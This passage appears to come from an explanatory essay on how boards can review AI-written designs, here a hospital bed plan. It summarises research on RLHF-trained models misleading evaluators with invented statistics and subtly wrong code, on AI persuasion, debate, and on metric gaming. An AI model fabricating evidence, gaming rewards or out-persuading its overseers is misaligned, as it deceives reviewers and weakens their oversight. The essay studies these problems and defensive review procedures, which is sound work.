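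The researchers used three imperfect rewards. For question answering, they used one reward model trained on people's ratings of answers and arguments for the same kind of question, and another trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two language models. For programming, they had too few human ratings, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for the problem. This imitated evaluators in a pilot study, who had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The programming reward correlated with people's verdicts almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 compared with 0.63).

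For each task, the researchers sampled 250 questions. Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers about a passage. They could read the passage and had three minutes for each question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups were paid more for correct verdicts, and no evaluator knew whether an answer came from a model before or after RLHF.

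| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False-approval rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, ratings for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

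Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness hardly improved. In the first setting, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. If about half the answers were right, greater leniency alone could not have produced that result, so the evaluators must also have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The false-approval rates for question answering are especially relevant to rationales. Wen and colleagues calculated them only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each question had two options, so both versions of the model must have defended the same wrong answer, and only their arguments differed. There were about 100 such questions in each setting, so the rise of 23 or 24 points is unlikely to be due to chance. But nobody judged the answers without an argument, so the experiment doesn't show whether the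 trained model's arguments were worse than none.

Before training, the model often undermined its own case, for instance by starting to argue for one option and ending up arguing for the other. Evaluators' comments suggest that after training it misled them by defending wrong answers more consistently, with subtler fallacies and with evidence it had invented or taken out of context. One evaluator approved a wrong answer about the economics of academic publishing because "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct", but the model had made up the statistics.

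The programs came without a rationale, so training changed the design itself. After training, wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator thought of, while those written before it typically failed the first. The later programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for. In one example, the evaluator's tests caught a program that passed 58% of the full set of tests but missed one that passed only 27%. A hospital board that ignored the three pages and judged only the bed plan could face the same problem if developers had trained the system on the approval of similar boards.

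The evaluators kept checking the later programs. They spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. On the reading questions, they used the full three minutes in both cases. Nguyen's idea that a clear account ends inquiry too early therefore doesn't explain these results well. An automatic check that reads a model's internal activity also failed. It did little better than guessing, although it had detected deliberately planted flaws in another model almost perfectly.

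As a control, the researchers trained models with rewards only for answers that were right and programs that passed every test. These models became more accurate, and false approval rose much less than under the imperfect rewards, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. Reviewers may therefore reject good designs from a system trained only to be right, because they cannot see why the designs are good. This risk is one motive for training models to give reasons that people can check.

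### Missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that much of this effect may come from flaws in the training setup. The reward models for question answering received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The language model was given only the start of each passage during training, which was not enough to determine the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. It therefore had little opportunity to learn to answer correctly and could mainly learn to argue convincingly.

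The critics repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward. With the original code, they too found that the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't rerun the programming experiment, but they found that its training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code.

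Nor did they repeat the human evaluation, and nobody else seems to have published a repeat of it. The repaired model may also have become better at defending the answers it still got wrong. Even so, false approvals could be rarer. If 28% of answers were wrong and people approved 70% of those, as in the original study, they would falsely approve about 20% of all answers. With half the answers wrong, the figure would be 35%. (This combines results from two experiments, so it is only an illustration.)

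Wen and colleagues, in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an online version of the critique, say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who lack time to check a long text. They add that common training software often shortens inputs, and that they never rewarded or instructed the models to deceive. The critics object that the paper doesn't mention these choices and presents its training as standard practice.

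The critics are right that the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when raters can check answers and the model knows enough to give good ones. In the equation's terms, merit could hardly vary in this setup, so training could improve little besides persuasiveness. For designs, though, engineers cannot always supply the equivalent of the missing passage, because nobody who rates a bed plan in October knows what the coming winter will bring. The hospital might still avoid the problem if the system understands wards well enough to produce better plans and raters can recognise at least some of them.

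### Out-persuading debaters and canvassers

The models in that experiment are several generations old, and newer ones are very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers compared the changes in ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

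| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | Extra shift produced by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters coached on the AI's methods | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, researched them in advance and competed for a first prize of £1,000. In the fourth experiment, canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 asked people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

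Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote 294 words per reply, while debaters wrote 54. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. That limit also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed minds more. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

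That last result is probably the most relevant to the hospital board. It suggests that readers may be swayed by the number of facts in a rationale without noticing which are wrong, so persuasiveness could have little to do with merit. But the participants read a rapid stream of messages in a survey, while the board can keep the three pages, look up the figures and ask a ward manager about them.

The AI competed against the debaters rather than trying to persuade them, so beating them doesn't show that it could persuade people with their skill, let alone people with expert knowledge of a design. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is also a very different decision from approving a plan one will have to answer for. As in the flood-budget study, the questions had no settled answer, so changing sides was not necessarily a mistake.

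The effects also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading does little to help a board that votes on the afternoon it reads the rationale, because the hospital may already have moved the beds by the time the board's enthusiasm fades.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how far AI persuasion moves people on average, which is not the quantity the selection model uses. A boost shared by all hundred plans would not change which one ranked first. How much merit the board loses by choosing among drafts depends on how much persuasiveness varies between plans compared with how much merit varies, and no study seems to have measured that for designs.

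## Review procedures that test the design apart from its rationale

A board that doesn't know how far to discount a persuasive rationale can rely less on it in its review. The board can judge the bed plan before reading the reasons, hear the opposite case, check claims one at a time, or question the system that wrote them. It can also look for evidence that doesn't depend on the three-page rationale. Researchers have tested most of these procedures on questions with known answers, but hardly any on designs.

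### Judging before reading the reasons

The easiest change would be to have the board read the plan and vote provisionally before it reads the three-page rationale.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea and two related ones. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a similar-tasting replacement with less. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after deciding for themselves, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

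| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice delayed or on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

On the meals the AI got wrong, overreliance fell from 64% to 48% when people did not see the advice immediately. They still did much worse on those meals than people without any AI. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that their accuracy when the AI was right fell slightly, from 72% to about 67%. So the delay probably prevented some false approvals but also caused some false rejections.

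These figures pool the three ways of delaying advice. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among them, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer works better than a short wait. People found the delayed designs more complex, and they overrelied least on the AI in the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefit also varied between participants. On meals the AI got wrong, those who enjoy effortful thinking made the best full substitution 2% of the time without a delay and 11% with one. For the others, the rate was 3% without a delay and 6% with one, a difference that could be chance.

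*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment in which 628 people recommended exercises with AI help. Some made their own choice first and then read why the AI's choice differed from it. Others immediately saw the AI's choice compared with the answer a typical person would give. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who chose first felt less competent and less in control. The paper also cites studies in which procedures that make people think harder took more time.

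A reviewer who judges the design before reading the rationale has something to compare the rationale with, but she may still abandon her first judgment. In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, all the medical students committed to a diagnosis before receiving advice, and wrong advice still led students to abandon correct diagnoses.

A first judgment of a design may also be of little use. The accountant cannot draft an alternative bed plan in an afternoon, and her first impression of this one might be a guess. She could more usefully write down which outcomes matter, what the plan should be compared with, and what would make her reject it. She would then not take her criteria from the three pages, though none of these experiments tested this approach.

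Reviewers can also use a provisional vote to find which facts to check. If four of twelve members approve the plan before reading the rationale and ten approve it afterwards, the chair can ask the six who switched which facts changed their minds, and someone can check those facts before the final vote.

### Reasons on both sides

In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. They hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one system argues for one answer and the judge can question it. A board that reads a three-page case for a plan and then questions its author is using a form of consultancy.

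*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported the most encouraging early results. Judges answered two-option questions about science-fiction stories that only the AI systems could read. The systems could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after consultancies and 60% without help.

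The researchers also had each system write up to 16 versions of an argument and submit the one that another model rated most persuasive. This is the same kind of selection as submitting the best of a hundred rationales. With AI judges, it lowered accuracy in consultancies and raised it in debates, because it increased debaters' persuasiveness more when they were defending the truth. Jones and colleagues, however, found in one experiment that the truth gave AI persuaders less of an advantage than human ones, and they suggest the advantage may shrink as models become more persuasive. The two results may be compatible, since Jones and colleagues' persuaders did not have to contend with an opponent or verified quotations.

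Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used AI judges and a wider range of tasks. Debate again beat consultancy but did not clearly beat letting the judge answer unaided. They also pointed out that consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

Two newer experiments with human judges did not use a hidden story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge factual claims about the disease. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues used claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and consultant.

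| Trial | Accuracy without help, or before it | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61% (consultancy), 63% (debate) | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51% (consultancy), 41% (debate) | 49% | 58% |

Without a hidden text, debate helped much less. Carro and colleagues' debate group improved by a statistically significant amount, but it started below chance, partly because the researchers had recruited many people with mistaken beliefs about the topic. The percentages imply about 92 people in that group and 80 in the consultancy group. With samples this small, the debate group's final accuracy of 58% is compatible with guessing, and its 9-point advantage over consultancy has a 95% interval from about −6 to 24 points.

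Debate's accuracy advantage in Rahman and colleagues' data depends on the consultant being wrong half the time. Going by their counts, judges ended up agreeing with the consultant in about 84% of sessions when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. If it had been right in 75% of sessions and judges had followed it at the same rates, they would have scored about 72% (0.75 × 84 + 0.25 × 37), slightly more than they did after debates. Debate would still have been much safer when the consultant was wrong, with judges accepting about 30% of the wrong answers instead of 63%, assuming debate works as well on those questions as on others.

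*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar situation. Its 192 participants each answered four two-option questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, with help from an AI system whose own answers were right 75% of the time. The half who first read the system's arguments for both answers scored 73%, which was not a significant improvement on the others' 69%. Both groups would have scored 75% by simply accepting the system's answers. Participants who read both arguments moved less towards the system's answer in general, and an exploratory analysis found that they did better on the questions it got wrong.

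These results may not carry over to a design. Each of Khan and colleagues' questions had two possible answers, one of them right, and the story contained the proof. Reviewers of a bed plan have neither two answers to choose between nor a document that settles the question. Two copies of the same model may also leave out the same things, so a debate about corridor waits could end without either side mentioning dying patients. A debate would probably help most where the two sides can cite hospital records and one side defends a specific alternative, such as earlier discharge.

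Time is another limit. Rahman and colleagues' judges took about 11 minutes per session to settle one factual claim. At that rate, a plan with 20 disputed claims would need nearly four hours. Using a cheaper model as the judge is risky because most of the AI judges that Carro and colleagues tested did not improve significantly. GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance.

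Combining people's votes looks more promising. When Carro and colleagues pooled the separate votes that human judges cast after a debate, accuracy rose from 43% to 63%. In groups that then discussed the question, accuracy did not improve (63% before, 62% after). A board whose members vote separately would keep most of the benefit without meeting to discuss the question.

### Breaking the case into checkable claims

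A long argument is hard to check as a whole, but a system can split it into single factual claims and show each one beside the evidence for or against it. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to medical answers from language models that look up documents.

Several of the same researchers then ran a randomised trial in which 356 oncology clinicians gave 7,476 ratings of how much they trusted AI treatment recommendations. Claim-by-claim checking had a very large effect for a change in presentation. It raised expressed trust to 66.5%, from 26.9% with a standard explanation, according to The Commonplace's *Weekly Research Digest* (2026).

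However, the clinicians may have come to trust recommendations more readily without getting better at telling sound ones from unsound ones. The Commonplace notes that researchers still need to evaluate the effect on actual decisions and outcomes. The most informative result would be trust ratings reported separately for correct and incorrect recommendations.

Reviewers can also be reassured by signs that a design has been checked, even when they have not absorbed the details of the checks. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, 2024), physicians rated a cancer model as more reliable after reading how it had been validated, but most could not describe the validation. The people who signed off the Nimrod safety case were similarly reassured by reports they had not studied.

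A reviewer can read every claim, find each one nearly certain, and still approve a plan that rests on a false one. If a plan depends on 20 independent claims and each is 98% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. That leaves a one-in-three chance that at least one is false.

Splitting an argument also loses the connections between its parts. *MedSNIP* (2026), a paper on checking medical statements, warns that rewriting "A because B" as two claims can hide an error when both are plausible but the link between them is not. The bed plan might state that another hospital appointed a coordinator and that its waits then fell. Both could be true even if the waits fell because the hospital opened a new ward. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) describes automatically split claims that lost their caveats or the size of an effect.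 "Coordinators may cut waits by ten minutes" could become "coordinators cut waits", which is easy to confirm but nearly useless to the board.

Checking the claims in a rationale won't reveal an assumption it leaves unstated, such as one about discharge times. The procedure works best when someone other than the author first lists what would have to be true for the plan to work, and then looks for those claims in the rationale.

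### Questioning the proposer

A reviewer who finds a gap will usually ask about it. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which GPT-4 often answered such questions with more persuasion. In the study, 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment, and the researchers logged 4,339 prompts. When consultants questioned an answer, GPT-4 first added statistics to support it. If they persisted, it apologised and flattered them but kept its conclusion, then used a widening range of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport.

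The study documents what GPT-4 wrote, but it is much weaker evidence about what the consultants decided, because Walsh reports neither how many of them abandoned a correct objection nor any comparison with a system that answered neutrally. The size of the study is also unclear. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) puts it at 244 consultants, perhaps because only 72 of them challenged the model. Stephen Downes, a commentator on educational technology, objects that the researchers tested a model from 2023 and that the task may have had no correct answer. It was reasonable for GPT-4 to defend its recommendation if the recommendation was itself reasonable.

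Questioning does sometimes work. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, participants gave the right answer in 72 conversations about questions that the AI had originally got wrong. In 40 of them, people had drawn out contradictions or pieced together the answer by approaching the question in different ways. In another 20, the AI had simply given the right answer this time. But when the same researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment by other people, they found that participants who went beyond one exchange with the AI were less often right on factual questions. (Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations.)

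How much a reviewer learns from questions depends on whether she can check the answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives each round two error rates, the chance that a check passes a false claim and the chance that the person carries out the check wrongly. If these are at most 20% and 10%, a false claim has at most a 30% chance of surviving one round and at most a 2.7% chance (0.3³) of surviving three independent rounds. If the accountant checks every answer by whether it sounds consistent with the three pages, the rounds are not independent, and a false claim that fits the pages could survive all of them.

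She should therefore ask for things that somebody can look up, such as the discharge time the plan assumes, which she can compare with last winter's records. Asking "Why are you confident?" is likely to get her another page of argument. She still has to know what to ask, however. The same paper notes that when people judged consultancies in an earlier experiment, they made many of their errors because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

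Looking for evidence outside the conversation, advice that Walsh also passes on, is worthwhile but not a complete remedy. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, participants researched an AI system's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Training reviewers has limits too. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI. Those who could consult ChatGPT answers with deliberately inserted errors scored lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who could consult answers without them. The course didn't prevent the errors from lowering scores, but the trial can't show whether it helped because everyone had taken it.

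### Training for checkable reasoning

Developers could also train systems to give reasons that a limited reviewer can check. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) tried this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a worked solution was correct. They then trained a larger model in two roles, both rewarded for solutions that the verifier accepted. The "helpful" version's solutions had to be correct, and the "sneaky" version's had to be incorrect. They repeated the cycle so that each new verifier learned from the incorrect solutions that had fooled the previous one.

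As training went on, people with little time to check became better at judging the helpful model's solutions, although the training had used the small verifier and no human judges. But they became worse at judging the sneaky model's solutions. The training therefore also made wrong solutions more convincing, so a reviewer who doesn't know which kind of system she is dealing with gains less than the first result suggests.

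A model trained only to get the right answer became more accurate than one also trained to make its solutions checkable, but its solutions were harder for people to check. Wen and colleagues similarly found that rewarding only correct answers produced arguments that evaluators found unconvincing. For a hospital, a slightly worse plan that the board can check may be preferable to a better one it has to take on faith, especially if the board cannot tell the better plan from a bad one.

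The method needs problems with known answers, because the verifier learns from solutions that the researchers have marked as right or wrong. School mathematics has plenty of these problems, but a hospital has only a handful of old bed plans, and nobody fully understands their results. Training on mathematics might teach a general habit of clear reasoning that carries over to bed plans, but the experiment did not test that.

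### Evidence that does not pass through the rationale

All the procedures so far still have the board judging arguments, whereas a pilot tests the plan directly. If the hospital tries the plan, whether waits fall does not depend on how well the three pages were written.

But small pilots are noisy. Suppose that patients on a ward wait an average of nine hours for a bed, that the plan would cut this to seven, and that weekly averages vary with a standard deviation of three hours. The hospital compares six weeks under the plan with six weeks without it. The difference has a standard error of 3 × √(2/6), or about 1.7 hours, so the pilot has only about a one-in-five chance of giving a statistically significant result. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 35 weeks with the plan and 35 without it, which is longer than the winter.

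The pilot could run on several wards at once. Four wards with the plan and four without would supply the same amount of data in nine weeks, and a flu outbreak would affect both groups. But the wards can affect one another. A coordinator who moves patients off the pilot wards may lengthen the queue on the others, which would make the plan look better than it is.

Noisy pilot results can also be interpreted in more than one way, as when the system's rationale attributed three bad weeks to a coordinator who was still learning. Recording the forecast before the pilot prevents most of this reinterpretation, because the system would have to state in advance how long the coordinator needs to learn the job and what the average wait will be afterwards.

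The hospital can also score such forecasts. A common method asks for the probability p that, say, waits will fall below seven hours, and charges a penalty of (p − 1)² if they do and p² if they don't. If the true chance is q, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when p equals q. A forecaster who cares only about the penalty does best by being honest. But exaggerating is cheap. Stating 80% when the truth is 60% adds only 0.04 to the expected penalty, and a system that developers trained to win approval may gain far more than that from the exaggeration. A plan that the board rejects also gets no score at all.

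If a system exaggerates its confidence, its track record will eventually show it. Suppose a system always claims to be 90% confident but is right 70% of the time. After ten forecasts, it will typically have been right seven times. A forecaster who really is right 90% of the time would get seven or fewer right in about 7% of such runs, and 14 or fewer right out of 20 in about 1%. A hospital with one plan a year would need 20 years to collect 20 forecasts, but twenty such hospitals using the same system could do it in one year by pooling their records.

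If the system has no track record, similar plans may have one, as they did for railways. Suppose that 20 earlier ward reorganisations were predicted to cut waits by two hours on average but cut them by 0.8. The board would then expect this plan to achieve about 40% of its predicted reduction, with waits falling from nine hours to 8.2. The only number it needs from the rationale is the predicted reduction. However, the estimate depends on which class of earlier plans is used for comparison. The rationale's author will prefer the class that did best, and hospitals tend to write up their successes, so somebody else should choose the class before looking at the results.

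Formal proof is the strictest of these checks where it applies. A computer can verify each step of a proof that a scheduling program never assigns two patients to one bed, and a persuasive rationale does not affect the result. The proof covers only the property that somebody specified, so it would not show that the beds are on the right wards or that the assumptions about patient arrivals hold in January.

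### Results as the judge

Some designs take so few resources to test that reviewers hardly need to judge them on paper. In the automated research described earlier, for example, language models carried out their own ideas and a program scored the results.

The optimizer's curse also affects choices based on measured results, because measurements include luck. If luck varies as much as merit, the top scorer among 50 ideas scores, on average, 3.18 standard deviations of merit above the mean, but its true merit averages only 1.59. Researchers can correct for this by testing the winner again, because the luck in the second test is independent and the result will average 1.59. Rereading a rationale doesn't help in this way, because the same three pages sway the reader in the same direction each time. A new reviewer would help little if most people find the same things persuasive.

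This is the main advantage of measured results over better arguments. It depends on being able to run the test quickly, undo the damage if the design fails, and measure what people care about.

Many designs, including the bed plan, fail the first condition. The hospital can look at earlier signs, such as how quickly staff clean beds in November, if it has recorded beforehand what it expects to see. An early sign can improve even if the result doesn't, since faster cleaning frees no beds if nobody is well enough to go home.

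A plan that closes a ward or sells a building fails the second condition, and so would running code that might escape its confinement. In such cases the board can only try the reversible parts first. It might appoint the coordinator this winter and leave the closure until next year, with a written rule for returning to the old arrangement if waits exceed a set level for two weeks running. This rule protects patients only against harm that appears promptly and that somebody measures. For the irreversible parts, the board has only arguments and the record of similar plans, and it would be reasonable to demand more of both.

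The third condition is the easiest to overlook because a measured result seems much more reliable than an argument. If the target is time spent in corridors, the hospital could meet it by moving patients into a side room and calling it an assessment lounge. The pilot would count as a complete success. A system trained on corridor waits might propose the lounge without any intent to deceive, and its forecast would be accurate.

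People who have not read the rationale are best placed to catch this. Before the pilot starts, the hospital could ask night nurses, porters and patients' families what would make them call the plan a failure. They would probably mention moving a dying patient at three in the morning. The hospital could then measure some of the things they name too.
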